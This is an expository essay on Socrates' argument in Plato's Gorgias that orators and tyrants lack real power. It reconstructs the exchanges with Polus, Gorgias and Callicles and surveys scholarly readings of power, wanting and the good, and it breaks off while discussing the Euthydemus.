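# The claim in Plato's Gorgias that orators and tyrants have no real power

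## The dialogue, the speakers and the words for power and wanting

The *Gorgias* is a dialogue by the Athenian philosopher Plato (about 428 to 348 BC) on oratory and how one ought to live. In it Socrates, Plato's teacher and usual main speaker, claims that orators and tyrants have less power than anyone else in their cities, even though they can kill, banish and confiscate property as they please. He says they do what seems best to them but hardly ever what they want. His listeners find this absurd. Benjamin Jowett, in the introduction to his translation, grouped the claim with two better-known paradoxes from the dialogue: that doing wrong is worse than suffering it, and that a wrongdoer is better off punished than unpunished.

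The short argument for the claim runs from 466a to 468e. (These numbers refer to the pages of a Renaissance edition of Plato, and modern editions print them in the margin.) Plato probably wrote the dialogue in the early 380s BC, the date given in Binghamton University's *Plato Gorgias*, about a decade after an Athenian jury condemned Socrates to death. No one can tell what year the conversation is set in, because one remark points to 405 BC and another treats the statesman Pericles, who died in 429, as recently dead. The argument does not depend on the date. "Socrates" here means Plato's character. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato on Rhetoric and Poetry* (2003) cautions that neither the historical Socrates nor Plato necessarily held the character's views.

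### Gorgias, Polus and Callicles

Socrates faces three opponents in turn, each less inhibited than the last. The first is Gorgias, who came from Leontini in Sicily. *Gorgias of Leontini and Plato's Gorgias* (Josh Wilburn, 2024) puts his birth around 485 BC. Gorgias led an embassy to Athens in 427, astonished the Athenians with his speaking, and made his living as a travelling orator for decades afterwards. In the dialogue he has just given a public display. Socrates arrives too late for it but doesn't mind, because he would rather ask Gorgias what his craft is.

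Polus is Gorgias' student, also a Sicilian, young and hot-headed. His name means "colt", and Socrates puns on it. Polus has written a treatise on oratory, which Socrates has read. Socrates makes his claim about power to Polus and argues for it almost entirely from things that Polus admits.

Callicles, Gorgias' host, is an Athenian aristocrat with political ambitions who takes over the argument once Polus has lost. Nobody mentions him outside this dialogue. Hobbs (1998), in *Callicles (late 5th century BC)*, thinks he was probably a real person, but the notes to Nichols' translation of Plato's *Gorgias* report that many readers suspect Plato invented him. He matters here mainly because he says outright what Polus only half assumes, that power is the ability to satisfy whatever desires one happens to have.

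### Why persuasion counted as power

Athens was a direct democracy, in which citizens met in an Assembly to vote on wars, treaties and public works. Large juries of ordinary citizens heard the speeches in lawsuits and voted on the verdict, and they could impose penalties including death, exile and the loss of property. A man who could persuade these crowds could get a great deal done, including ruining an enemy. Wilburn gives the example of Alcibiades, who persuaded the Assembly to invade Sicily against the advice of the more cautious Nicias. The invasion ended badly. Wilburn also cites the historian Xenophon's account of Proxenus, who went to study with Gorgias because he wanted great power.

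At 452d-e Gorgias calls the ability to persuade the greatest good, a source of freedom for those who have it and of rule over others in their own city. He tells Socrates that this ability will make the doctor and the trainer your slaves, and that the businessman will turn out to be making his money for you. Socrates suggests that a city that needs walls or harbours asks builders for advice. Gorgias points out that Athens owes its walls and dockyards to the advice of Themistocles and Pericles, who were speakers and not builders. He adds that patients who refused medicine or surgery from his brother, a doctor, gave way when Gorgias talked to them. He also claims that if an orator and a doctor competed before the Assembly for the post of public physician, the orator would get it.

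Barney (2010), in *Gorgias' Defense*, calls this the manipulative conception of rhetoric, on which oratory gets other people to work for the speaker's good against their own. She also notes how quickly Gorgias becomes defensive. He compares oratory to boxing. If a pupil learns to box and then beats up his father, the pupil is to blame, because the teacher passed on the skill for just use. On this view, a power is distinct from the use someone makes of it.

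Gorgias cannot maintain this position. Under questioning he says that he would teach justice to any pupil who did not already know it, and he agrees that whoever has learned what is just is a just man and never wishes to act unjustly. It follows that no pupil of his could misuse oratory, so the comparison with boxing fails. Polus then breaks in and complains that Gorgias made the admission about justice only out of shame.

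### Craft and knack

Polus asks Socrates what he himself takes oratory to be. Socrates answers (462b to 466a) that it is a knack for producing pleasure and gratification, not a craft, and that it is a part of flattery.

Socrates distinguishes a craft (*technē*) from a knack (*empeiria*) in two ways. A craft aims at what is best for the thing it looks after, whereas a knack aims at what is pleasant. A craftsman can also explain the nature of what he applies and the cause of its effects, whereas someone with a knack has only found by experience that certain things work. He then says that body and soul can each be in good condition or merely seem to be. Four crafts care for their real condition, and four kinds of flattery imitate those crafts.

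| What it concerns | Craft, aiming at the good | Knack that imitates it, aiming at pleasure |
|---|---|---|
| Body | Gymnastics | Cosmetics |
| Body | Medicine | Cookery |
| Soul | Legislation | Sophistry |
| Soul | Justice (as courts administer it) | Oratory |

Socrates says that oratory stands to justice as cookery stands to medicine. The cook pretends to know which foods are best for the body, and if he and a doctor had to compete before an audience of children, or of men with no more sense than children, the doctor would starve. Socrates is answering Gorgias' boast. Gorgias had already conceded (459a) that the orator out-persuades the doctor only among people who know nothing of medicine. The orator does win over the crowd, but this is no evidence that he knows what is good for anyone.

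Socrates mostly states this scheme rather than arguing for it. He offers to defend it if anyone objects, but Polus does not take up the offer. This later weakens Polus' position, because the first part of the argument about power depends on the scheme. Brown and Shaw observe in *Socrates and Coherent Desire* (2024) that Polus goes on admiring orators after hearing that they have no expertise. He is impressed by their standing, and asks whether good orators are really regarded as worthless flatterers in their cities. Socrates replies that they do not count for anything, and Polus asks how that can be when they have the greatest power there.

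### The Greek words

Seven terms carry the discussion from here on.

| Greek | Usual translations | Meaning in this argument |
|---|---|---|
| *dunamis* | power, capacity, ability | The word in dispute between Socrates and Polus |
| *boulesthai* | to want, to wish | The attitude a person has to the good end for which he acts |
| *dokein beltiston* | to seem best, to see fit | What a person judges best to do, rightly or wrongly |
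| *nous* | intelligence, sense | The understanding that marks a practitioner of a craft |
| *technē* | craft, art, expertise | A skill that can explain what it does and aims at a good |
| *empeiria* | knack, experience | A skill that works by experience and aims at pleasure |
| *eudaimonia* | happiness, successful living | What a person has when his life goes well; for Polus, the reward of wielding power |

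*Dunamis* is broader than "power" in the political sense. When Socrates first asks about the *dunamis* of Gorgias' craft (447c), he is asking what it can do, as one might ask of a drug. Gorgias answers that it brings freedom and rule. Winn, in *The Common Origins of Philosophical and Political Power in Plato's Gorgias*, points out that Gorgias presents the power of oratory as close to political power, if not the same thing, and refuses to confine it to any one subject. A craft is usually thought to have a definite field of knowledge, so a power over every subject does not seem to be a craft.

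The discussion with Polus involves two ideas of power, which this report calls *bare power* and *Socratic power*. Bare power, which Polus admires in tyrants, is the ability to bring about whatever one sees fit, whether or not it is good. Socratic power is the ability to do what one wants, where what one wants is one's real good. Socrates calls only the second kind power.

The argument therefore depends on the verb *boulesthai*, "to want". Polus uses it in an everyday way, as if wanting to do a thing and seeing fit to do it were the same. He had good authority for linking it with power, since Wilburn shows that the historical Gorgias repeatedly coupled the two in his speeches. In the defence Gorgias wrote for Palamedes, a hero of the Trojan War whom Odysseus falsely accused of treason, Palamedes argues that he could not have committed the crime even if he had wished to, and would not have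 wished to even if he could. Socrates and Gorgias agree that an action needs both a wish, which sets the end, and power, which supplies the means, but they disagree about what people wish for.

The other half of the contrast, what "seems best" to a man, may be a considered judgment. The Athenians used the same verb, *dokein*, to record their decrees as what "seemed good" to the people, and a tyrant may have thought hard before deciding that an execution was best for him. Brown and Shaw therefore speak of "thinking best". Socrates accuses tyrants of judging wrongly, not of acting on impulse.

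*Nous* also means more here than cleverness. Socrates grants that the orator has a shrewd spirit and a gift for handling people, but denies him the kind of *nous* that goes with a craft. Socrates challenges Polus to show that orators have *nous* and that oratory is a craft (466e-467a). Heinemann, in *Grg. 466A-468E (Zeyl's tr.)*, an annotated text of the passage, follows the scholar Terry Penner in treating this as a single task.

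### The passage in two stages

Polus asks whether orators, like tyrants, put to death anyone they want and banish anyone they see fit. Socrates objects that this is two questions, then answers both (466d-e). He says that orators and tyrants have the least power in their cities because, in Donald Zeyl's translation, "they do just about nothing they want to", although they do whatever they see most fit.

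The first (466b-467a) is about power and benefit. Polus agrees that power is good for the one who has it, and that it is bad for a person without *nous* to do whatever he sees fit. Socrates means these admissions to show that bare power is not great power. To credit orators with great power, Polus must first prove that they have *nous*, which brings him back to the scheme of crafts and knacks that he did not challenge earlier.

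Polus offers no such proof. He calls the claim outrageous, and Socrates lets him choose whether to ask the questions or answer them. Polus chooses to answer, partly to find out what Socrates can possibly mean.

The second stage (467c-468e) is about wanting. Socrates begins with people who swallow unpleasant medicine or set out on dangerous voyages, and asks whether they want what they are doing or the thing they do it for. He then turns to killing, banishing and confiscating, which people do because they suppose it will be better for them. He means to show that people can do what seems best to them without doing what they want, and that this happens whenever they are wrong about what will be better for them. Polus sees where the argument is going, and Socrates twice has to ask him why he does not answer.

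Polus finally accepts a weaker conclusion than Socrates' claim at 466d-e that orators and tyrants do almost nothing they want. At 468e Socrates concludes only that a man can do as he sees fit in his city without having great power or doing what he wants. Brown and Shaw hold that the argument about wanting does not show that orators and tyrants actually fail in this way. Socrates needs further premises about justice to show that, and he defends them only after Polus has brought up a real tyrant, Archelaus of Macedon.

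## Is power by definition good for the one who has it?

Polus asks whether orators do not have the greatest power in their cities (466b). Socrates says they do not, if by power Polus means something good for the one who has it. Polus replies that of course he does, and Socrates concludes at once that orators have the least power of anyone in the city. Polus thought he was agreeing to a platitude, and he now has to work out what he has conceded.

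### The argument from intelligence

In Plato's text the argument comes out in pieces, between Polus' protests. In order, it runs:

1. Power is good for the one who has it. (Polus agrees at 466b and again at 466e.)
2. Doing whatever seems best to one, without intelligence, is not good for the one who does it. (Polus agrees at 466e.)
3. So doing whatever seems best to one, without intelligence, is not power.
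4. Orators lack intelligence, because oratory is a knack and not a craft.
5. So orators who do whatever seems best to them do not have power in doing it.

Polus never accepts the fourth step, so Socrates concludes only that if Polus does not refute him, orators and tyrants get no good from doing as they see fit.

Wolfsdorf (2008), in *Gorgias 466a4–468e5*, reconstructs the argument in much this way and judges it valid. He also points out that it does not depend on the difference between doing what one wants and doing what seems best. Socrates announces that difference here but uses it only in the second stage.

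Socrates claimed that orators have the *least* power in the city, but these steps show at most that one thing they do is not power. Wolfsdorf finds a reason for the stronger claim in the account of flattery just before. Orators persuade by giving pleasure and seek it themselves, but pleasure is only a semblance of the good, so the most effective orators miss the most good. Socrates does not spell this out for Polus. He also includes tyrants in his conclusion (467a), although he has argued only that oratory is a knack. Polus introduced tyrants as a comparison, and so far nobody has discussed whether a tyrant has intelligence.

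It is also unclear what orators are supposed to be ignorant of. A doctor, in Wolfsdorf's example, knows what health is and how to produce it. If oratory deals in pleasure, then denying that it is a craft seems to mean that orators do not know what pleasure is or how to produce it. That would not help Socrates, because a man might please crowds by guesswork and still know what is good for himself. Wolfsdorf therefore takes Socrates to mean that orators do not know what the good is or how to produce it. On this reading the step works, but it also assumes that orators mistake pleasure for the good, which Socrates has not defended to Polus. Polus could have challenged him on this. Brown and Shaw think that Polus, like Gorgias, supposes that anyone can easily know what is good, fine and just. On that view orators would have all the intelligence they need, but Polus does not argue this.

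Polus also misses the gap between having a power and using it. The argument moves from an opening premise about what is good to have to one about what is good to do. An orator might be better off for being able to banish his enemies even if he would be wise never to do so. Gorgias had separated a power from its use when he compared oratory to boxing, and Polus, his student, could have done the same. This would not have helped him for long, because a man without intelligence will not know when not to use his power.

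### Four claims that conflict

Brown and Shaw find four claims about power in this exchange. Polus accepts all of them, and they cannot all be true.

| Claim | Socrates | Polus |
|---|---|---|
| Power is the ability to do what one wants | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Doing what one wants is the same as doing what one thinks best | Rejects it | Keeps it until 468d |
| Doing what one thinks best without intelligence is bad for the one who does it | Keeps it | Keeps it |
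| Power is good for the one who has it | Keeps it | Keeps it |

The contradiction arises with an orator who has no intelligence but can do whatever he thinks best. If doing what he thinks best is the same as doing what he wants, then he can do what he wants, and so he has power. But doing what he thinks best is bad for him, so his power is bad for him. This contradicts the claim that power is good for whoever has it.

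Socrates escapes by denying that wanting and thinking best are the same. Polus at this point gives up nothing.

Polus could instead have dropped the claim that power is good for its possessor, and said that orators have great power and sometimes ruin themselves with it. This is the natural reply for anyone who thinks of power apart from its benefits, but Polus would have lost his reason for admiring orators. He could also have amended the definition, so that power is the ability to do *intelligently* what one wants. The first stage of the argument doesn't rule out this change, which would have let him keep treating what one wants and what one thinks best as the same. Socrates needs another argument to show that they differ.

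Whether Polus's four claims contradict each other depends on how good power is meant to be. People say that money is good for those who have it, and they still say so after hearing of an heir who drank himself to death. If power is good only in that loose sense, and acting without intelligence is only sometimes harmful, Polus can hold all four claims without contradiction. Brown and Shaw reply that this sense is too weak for Polus, because he and Gorgias rank oratory above every other craft on the grounds that the power it brings enables a man to live well. If power is as good as that, Socrates only has to show that an unintelligent man will not live well by doing what he thinks best, rather than that he will always harm himself by it.

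This also makes a small shift in the text harmless. At 466e Polus says only that acting without intelligence is *not good*. At 467a Socrates says that Polus called it *bad*, and Polus doesn't object. Socrates needed only the weaker statement to refute him.

### Whether Socrates changes the meaning of the word

Scholars have objected most to the premise that power is good for its possessor. Wolfsdorf collects several of their objections. Terence Irwin, in his 1979 commentary, called Socrates' reply to Polus deliberately paradoxical and overstated. Roslyn Weiss wrote in 1992 that Socrates distorts the ordinary sense of power, since people commonly regard being powerful as nothing more than being able to do whatever one pleases. She thought Socrates himself ordinarily regarded it that way too. Terry Penner wrote in 1991 that the argument would be "a cheat" if Socrates were simply redefining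 the key term, but he went on to argue that Socrates is doing something else.

Someone would be cheating in this way if he claimed to prove that the richest man in town is poor, but used "rich" to mean contented. His listeners might learn something about the man's state of mind, but nothing about his money.

Wolfsdorf answers that Socrates' premise is only that power *of the sort effective orators have* is good for its possessor. Nobody in the conversation has asked whether power in general is always good for its possessor. Polus already accepts the narrower premise. He has said that orators have the greatest power, and when Socrates asks whether he means this as praise of what they have, he says emphatically that he does. Wolfsdorf adds that the word often carries such praise in English too, as when people call someone capable or say that she has a powerful mind. On this reading, Socrates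 need not deny that orators can sway a crowd.

This clears Socrates of cheating, but it also makes his conclusion less startling. If the premise is only Polus' opinion of the orators' power, then the argument refutes only that opinion. A man whom an orator has just driven into exile can accept every step and still say that the orator has a great deal of power, because he never thought that it did the orator any good. For him, "orators have no power" can mean only that they lack the valuable thing Polus believed they had.

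Ian Campbell (2017), in *Power, Getting What You Want, and Happiness*, defends the argument more fully. He observes that interpreters tend either to find it invalid or to say that Socrates uses "power" and "want" in peculiar senses. Campbell holds that it is valid and relies only on Polus's own conventional use of both words. He reaches this view by reading the argument together with the conversation that follows, up to 472d. Part of that conversation supports him, since Polus denies that a man who can kill anyone he likes has great power.

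### The man with a dagger

Polus has by then conceded the second stage, but he still thinks Socrates would gladly take the chance to do as he saw fit in the city. Socrates says he would turn down a tyrant's power, if they both mean the same thing by it. Polus repeats his definition of it as the freedom to do anything one sees fit in one's city, to kill and banish people and manage everything at one's own discretion (469c).

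Socrates then imagines himself in the crowded marketplace with a dagger under his arm, telling Polus that by a wonderful chance he has just acquired the power of a tyrant. If he sees fit that anyone there should die, or have a broken head or a torn cloak, it will happen at once. Socrates expects that if Polus doubted this and were shown the dagger, he would answer that at this rate everyone would have great power, since anyone could set fire to any house he liked, or to the Athenian dockyards and warships. Polus agrees that this is not great power. Asked why not, he says that a man who behaves like this is certain to be punished by the city.

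Socrates draws a general conclusion from that answer (470a-b). Since punishment is bad, Polus must think little of the dagger because using it is bad for the person who holds it. Socrates concludes that Polus again accepts that doing as one sees fit is good, and is great power, when it brings benefit, and is otherwise bad, and small power.

The example embarrasses Polus because the man with the dagger can kill at his own discretion, which was one of Polus' favourite signs of power, yet Polus does not envy him. Polus explains his reaction by what is good for the man, which suits Socrates, but he could have explained it in other ways. Presumably the man would like to kill someone and then go home, and the city will stop him from going home. A tyrant can do both, so the man has less *bare* power than a tyrant, because he can bring about less of what he sees fit. The reply that Socrates imagines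 for Polus already contains another explanation. Anyone can get hold of a dagger, and people usually call a man's power great by comparison with what others can do.

A better test would be a man who kills whenever he sees fit, always escapes punishment, and is still worse off for it. Socrates thinks an unjust tyrant is such a man, but he cannot say so to Polus without relying on premises about justice that Polus rejects.

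Socrates and Polus agree that power depends on benefit, but they mean different things by "benefit". When Polus says that punishment is bad, Socrates does not challenge the answer and uses it in his argument. Two pages later (472e), he claims that a wrongdoer is *less* wretched if he is punished than if he goes free. So in Socrates' own view, punishment is not what makes the dagger worthless to the man who uses it.

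The formula also gives odd results when luck is involved, because it mentions benefit but not intelligence. Suppose a foolish tyrant banishes a man on a whim, and the man turns out to have been planning to poison him. The banishment did the tyrant a great deal of good, so by the formula it was an exercise of great power. But by the argument from intelligence, a man who acts without understanding has no power at all. Socrates could reconcile the two by requiring that a powerful man secure benefits reliably, but he does not say this to Polus. As the formula stands, nobody could tell how much power a tyrant had exercised until they knew how his action had turned out.

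### Power to do harm

In Plato's *Hippias Major*, Socrates speaks of power differently than he does to Polus. He and the sophist Hippias discuss what makes things *kalon*, which can mean "fine" or "beautiful", and consider whether it is usefulness (295c-e). Ships, musical instruments and even laws seem fine so far as they are useful, and a thing is useful for whatever it has the power to accomplish, so power would be fine too. Hippias is delighted, and adds that in politics nothing is finer than to be powerful in one's own city and nothing more disgraceful than to be powerless.

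Socrates then objects that people can do only what they have the power to do, yet from childhood on they do many more bad things than good ones, often without meaning to go wrong (Harold North Fowler's translation, Perseus Digital Library). So, he argues, they must have had the power to do those bad things. Hippias agrees that power to do something bad is far from fine, and narrows his claim to say that power is fine when it is power to do good.

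People who go wrong without meaning to are in the same position as the tyrant Socrates describes to Polus, who does what seems best to him but fails to get what is good. Socrates tells Hippias that such people have power, and concludes that power is not always fine. In his conversation with Polus, he instead accepts that power is good and concludes that the tyrant has hardly any.

Wolfsdorf sees no inconsistency, because he reads Socrates as only spelling out what Polus means by power. Brown and Shaw think Socrates can also accept the premise himself. If people only ever want what is good for them, then the ability to do what they want is always good, and Socrates can call this ability power. He can still recognise another kind of power, the ability to do what merely seems best, which is only sometimes good. Brown and Shaw compare this to his treatment of courage, which he calls good without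 qualification in some dialogues, while in others he says it does harm when wisdom does not guide it.

In Plato's *Hippias Minor* (366b-c), Socrates says that a man has power if he does what he wishes when he wishes, leaving aside illness and similar obstacles. Hippias, for instance, has the power to write Socrates' name. Socrates and Polus share this definition, but here Socrates applies it without asking whether the action is good. Hippias is an expert in arithmetic, so he has the most power to tell the truth about what three times seven hundred is, and also the most power to lie about it, since an ignorant man who wished to lie might give the right answer by accident.

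The arithmetic example suggests a reason for linking power with intelligence that does not assume power is good. People who do not understand what they are doing often miss their aim, whether it is good or bad. But the liar needs to know only arithmetic, just as a tyrant who wants a rival dead needs to know only how to get him killed. To use this against tyrants, Socrates has to show that they are really aiming at their own good.

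### The tyrant's friend

Late in the *Gorgias* Socrates himself speaks of the kind of power that Polus admires. Callicles has warned him that he cannot defend himself, and that anyone who likes can box his ears, take his property or put him to death. Socrates answers (509c-511a) that there are two evils to guard against, doing injustice and suffering it, and that doing it is the greater. He asks whether wishing to avoid suffering injustice is enough to avoid it, and Callicles says that a man obviously needs power. Socrates then asks whether not wishing to *do* injustice is enough to avoid doing it, or whether that too takes some power and craft. He reminds Callicles that Polus had agreed with him that no one does wrong because he wishes to. If people do wrong in spite of their wishes, wishing is evidently not enough to prevent it. Callicles grants that avoiding doing injustice also takes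 a power, though mainly to let Socrates finish.

Socrates goes on to say that the way to avoid suffering injustice is to be a ruler or tyrant, or a friend of the regime. A savage and uneducated tyrant will fear anyone much better than himself and despise anyone much worse. His only real friend will be a man of his own character, who praises and blames the same things and is willing to obey him. An ambitious young man in such a city should therefore train himself from an early age to share his master's likes and dislikes. He will then have great power, and nobody will wrong him with impunity. But he will also be well placed to commit as much injustice as possible and escape the penalty, and imitating his master will have ruined his soul.

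Socrates cannot be using "power" here only for what is good for its possessor. He says without reservation that the tyrant's friend will have great power in the city. When he then says that the young man has great power, he adds "as your party maintain", which might suggest that he is only borrowing the phrase, but soon afterwards he says that the power the man has got helped to corrupt him. A little later (513e-514a) he puts power beside wealth, as something that does people no good unless those who are to acquire it have fine intentions.

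Socrates makes a similar point about skills that save lives. A ship's pilot brings passengers safely from Aegina to Athens for only two obols and does not boast about it. Socrates says the pilot knows that he has put them ashore no better in body or soul than when they came aboard, so he cannot tell which of them he helped by keeping them from drowning and which he harmed. The pilot is able to save their lives, but whether that does them any good depends on how they live.

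Brown and Shaw cite this part of the dialogue as evidence that Socrates uses "power" in two senses. Winn puts more weight on what Socrates keeps from Gorgias, arguing that he reforms Gorgias' idea of power as the greatest good by insisting that real power always involves justice. Her reading fits what Socrates says to Polus better than what he says about the tyrant's friend, whose power grows along with his injustice.

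We may not need to suppose that "power" has two meanings. A power is a power to do something, and a man can have one power and lack another. The tyrant's friend has the power to protect himself but not the power to keep from doing injustice, and "power" can mean the same thing in both cases. Confusion starts when people say that a man has great power without saying what he has the power to do. Polus and Socrates would both answer, as the *Hippias Minor* does, that he can do what he wants. They disagree about whether a man who can kill, banish and confiscate as he sees fit can do what he wants.

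## The argument that doing what seems best is not doing what one wants

Socrates takes up this disagreement at 467c, starting with the examples of people who take nasty medicine and traders who go to sea. Within about a page, Polus agrees that a tyrant can kill a man without doing what he wants.

Socrates soon leaves the traders behind, but a trader's case can illustrate the whole argument. Suppose a merchant borrows money, loads a ship with wine and sails for Egypt to get rich. A storm sinks the ship, and he comes home with debts he will never repay.

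### The steps

| Passage | What Polus accepts | The merchant |
|---|---|---|
| 467c-d | A patient wants health, not the medicine. A trader wants wealth, not the voyage. | He wants to be rich. He does not want weeks of danger at sea. |
| 467d-e | Whenever someone acts for the sake of something, he wants that thing and not the act. | What he wants in sailing is wealth. |
| 467e-468a | Everything is good, bad or intermediate. Wisdom, health and wealth are good and their opposites bad. Sitting, walking, running and sailing are intermediate, and so are sticks and stones. | Wealth is good and poverty is bad. Sailing is intermediate, because some voyages make men rich and others drown them. |
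| 468a-b | People do intermediate things for the sake of good ones. They walk when they think it better to walk, and stand still when they think that better. | He sails because he thinks it better than staying at home. |
| 468b | People kill, banish and confiscate because they suppose it is better for them than not doing so. | He has the same kind of reason for sailing as a tyrant has for killing. |
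| 468b-c | So people do not want to kill, banish or confiscate as such. They want to if it is beneficial, and if it is harmful they do not. | He wants to sail if it is beneficial. If it is harmful, he does not. |
| 468d | A man who kills because he supposes it is better for him, when in fact it is worse, does what he sees fit but not what he wants. | The voyage ruined him. He did what seemed best to him, but not what he wanted. |
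| 468d-e | Such a man does not have great power, if great power is something good. | He could sail wherever he saw fit, but this did not give him great power. |

The division into good, bad and intermediate gives Socrates a reason for a generalisation he had drawn from only two examples. Brown and Shaw explain that people want ends rather than acts because the ends are good, while acts such as sailing are, as kinds of act, neither good nor bad. They add that Socrates has so far kept to the agent's own point of view. The merchant goes to sea because wealth seems good to him, and he would say so himself.

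When Socrates discusses killing and banishing, he says that we do these things because we suppose it better "for us". Heinemann notes that the words "for us" have not come up before, and doubts that they add anything to "good", because if they did, Socrates would be deceiving Polus. The words would matter in the case of a citizen who votes to banish someone for the city's sake and expects to gain nothing from it. But Polus is thinking of tyrants, and he already supposes that they act for their own benefit.

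Polus has another reason not to object. Barney points out in *Plato on the Desire for the Good* that the idea was common before Plato. In the speech Gorgias wrote for him, Palamedes says that people do everything either to gain some profit or to escape some loss. Polus could hardly disagree with his own teacher about this. Someone else might object that an angry man sometimes banishes a friend knowing that he will regret it, but Socrates does not discuss such people here.

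### Whether people want the means

At 467d-e Polus agrees that a man who acts for the sake of something does not want the thing he does, but at 468c he agrees that people do want to kill, banish and confiscate if it is beneficial. If the merchant had reached Egypt and sold his wine at a profit, 467d-e would imply that he did not want to sail, and 468c that he did. In a 1984 article that Wolfsdorf answers at length, Kevin McTighe counted this contradiction among the argument's fallacies.

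Wolfsdorf thinks it uncharitable to read Socrates as contradicting himself within a single page. He distinguishes wanting a thing for its own sake from wanting it as a means. On his reading, Socrates speaks loosely at 467d-e and means that the merchant does not want the voyage for its own sake. Socrates is more exact at 468c, where he says that people do not want to kill or banish "simply so", but do want to if something good comes of it. Wolfsdorf grants that the examples are loaded, since hardly anyone likes nasty medicine or a rough sea. He thinks Socrates chose them to make the difference between means and ends clear, rather than to trick Polus.

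Another reason to side with Wolfsdorf is that if people never wanted anything they did for the sake of something else, hardly anybody would ever do what he wants. A merchant would not be doing what he wants at sea, however rich the voyage made him, and neither would a just ruler when he banished a traitor. Socrates' argument would then be no criticism of tyrants. To single out the people who are mistaken, he has to allow that people want a means when it leads to something good.

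People sing and play games with no further end, just because they like to, and a cruel tyrant might kill for the same reason. Wolfsdorf sets such acts aside because Socrates generalises only about what people do for the sake of something else. He also sees no reason to think Polus a sadist, since Polus is attracted to the tyrant's power rather than to the killing.

Brown and Shaw prefer to include these acts in the argument. They say an end can lie in the act itself, as when someone helps a friend in returning a weapon to him. Returning weapons is sometimes good and sometimes bad, so it is still intermediate, even if on this occasion returning the weapon and helping the friend are the same act. Barney gives the example of someone who plays basketball purely for the joy of it but can still have a joyless game, so even then the act can occur without achieving its end.

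A tyrant who kills for pleasure could be disappointed in the same way. But if he enjoys the killing, Socrates has no answer to him yet. Socrates has told Polus that pleasure and the good are different, but he has not argued for this.

### Expected and actual benefit

Before leaving port, the merchant would have said that he wanted to sail. Socrates seems to imply that this was false because of a storm that had not happened yet. Many readers think the argument goes wrong here.

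Barney explains the difficulty with the help of two claims that she finds in several of Plato's dialogues. What she calls the Appearance thesis is that everyone desires what he takes to be good. The Reality thesis is that everyone desires only what is in fact good. She sets out Socrates' reasoning in three steps, using the tyrant Archelaus and the killing of his enemies. With the merchant in his place, they run:

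A. The merchant wants to sail if it is better for him to do so.

B. If it is better for him, he wants to sail. If it is not better for him, he does not want to sail.

C. If he sails and it is not better for him, he does not do what he wants.

Step A fits the Appearance thesis, since the merchant wants to sail because he expects to profit. Step C fits the Reality thesis, since the actual result, not his expectation, decides whether he did what he wanted. Step B can be read either way. The merchant might well say on the quay, "If it won't pay, I don't want to go," meaning that he would stop wanting to go if he came to think it would not pay. Socrates takes such a statement to mean that if the voyage will not *in fact* pay, the merchant does not want to go, whatever he thinks. Barney calls this an equivocation and notes that Polus is reluctant to answer at just this point.

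Barney also mentions a difficulty that Sergio Tenenbaum pointed out to her. Socrates is entitled to say that the merchant wants *not* to make a voyage that will do him no good. But the merchant can want that and still want to make this voyage, because he does not know that it will ruin him. She thinks Plato simplifies by treating not wanting to do something as the same as wanting not to do it.

McTighe had made a similar charge. "People want good things" can mean that people want whatever they value as good, or that they want the things that really are good. McTighe argued that Polus agrees to the first claim, since the list of goods only repeats popular opinion, and that Socrates then draws a conclusion that follows only from the second. Roslyn Weiss thought that Socrates distances himself from the list by attributing it to Polus, and that he eases the shift by changing from "good things"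 to "the good" at 468b. In her view this stage of the argument is invalid, but the flaw is an unavoidable side effect of weaning Polus off his admiration for killing and banishing.

Wolfsdorf denies any shift. The Greek singular and plural can each carry either meaning, so the change of number is not evidence of one. Socrates also asks Polus what things *are* good, not what people think is good. In this conversation wealth counts as good, and the merchant wants it but fails to get it.

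This is convincing if the conclusion is modest. "Doing what one wants" might mean taking the steps one wants to take, or it might mean getting what one took them for. Wolfsdorf thinks Socrates means the second. On this reading, the merchant who sailed but did not get rich did not do what he wanted, though he can still have wanted to sail. It is not strange that a storm could decide whether he did what he wanted, because storms do decide whether merchants get rich. However, Socrates seems to claim more at 468c, where he says that if such acts are harmful, people do not want to do them. This claim is about which desires people have, and not only about whether they satisfy them.

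Others have defended the stronger claim. Barney reports that Terry Penner called the argument "an entirely successful refutation", and that Heda Segvic defended it by arguing that Socrates has been talking all along about things that are good, not things that people merely think good. But Segvic admitted that in that case Polus agrees only because he misunderstands what Socrates is asking.

Brown and Shaw think the argument moves gradually from the agent's point of view to the facts. The patient and the merchant know what they are aiming at, and "if beneficial" can refer either to what they think is beneficial or to what actually is. Socrates does not speak plainly of an act that is in fact worse until 468d. Brown and Shaw take his considered view to be that what a person wants is good both in his own eyes and in fact. They grant that this view needs an explanation of wanting that Socrates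 does not give Polus here.

In *The Good and Its Guises*, Chafets (2021) tries to save the argument exactly as Plato wrote it by putting the condition inside the desire. The merchant wants *to sail, provided that sailing is good*, so the shipwreck matters because of what he himself wanted. Chafets gives the example of Astrid, a student who knows which of two colleges is best for her. Her parents prefer the other one, so they doctor the letter accepting its offer and leave it on her desk, where she expects the letter to the college she has chosen. She signs and posts it. She wanted to send the letter on the desk only provided that it was the right letter, so she did not do what she wanted, although that desire still explains why she posted it.

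Astrid mistook one letter for another, and she would say so as soon as someone showed her the address. The merchant, however, knew that he was sailing to Egypt with a cargo of wine, and was wrong only about how the voyage would turn out. Chafets has another version of Astrid's story that is closer to the merchant's case. In it, her parents have brought her up to admire the bad college, and she chooses it without hesitation. Chafets holds that in this version too, she does not want to go there. He admits that this has odd consequences, since throughout her time as a student she would not want to stay awake in class or complete her exams, even while she was doing so.

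The Greek may also count against Chafets's reading. Heinemann takes the words "if they are beneficial" to qualify "we want" rather than "to do". If so, Socrates is describing when people want to do these things, but Chafets needs the condition to be part of what they want.

Good luck raises a different problem. Suppose the shipwreck leaves the merchant stranded abroad while a plague kills most of his neighbours at home. The voyage benefited him by keeping him away from the plague, so according to 468c he wanted to make it, even though he went to sea for wealth and got none.

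According to Chafets, Agnes Callard holds that a person does what he wants only if he gets the kind of good he had in mind. In her example, a tyrant who fears being poisoned mistakes his greatest supporter for an enemy and exiles her. He fails by his own standard, because he has sent away the person who would have protected him. Chafets replies that Socrates must have a further objection to tyrants. Archelaus murdered his rivals and ruled Macedon for 14 years, so he got what he was after, but Socrates will still say that he failed.

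Callard's account fits the patient and the merchant better, and Chafets' fits what Socrates goes on to say about tyrants. If a man can get exactly what he was after and still not have done what he wanted, something must be wrong with what he was after.

### Whether wealth is good

Socrates lists wisdom, health and wealth together as goods, and Polus agrees. In other dialogues Socrates says that wealth and health are good only for people who use them wisely. He reaches this conclusion in the *Euthydemus* (278e-282a) with a boy called Cleinias. They start by agreeing that everyone wants to prosper, and that people prosper by having good things such as riches, health and good looks.

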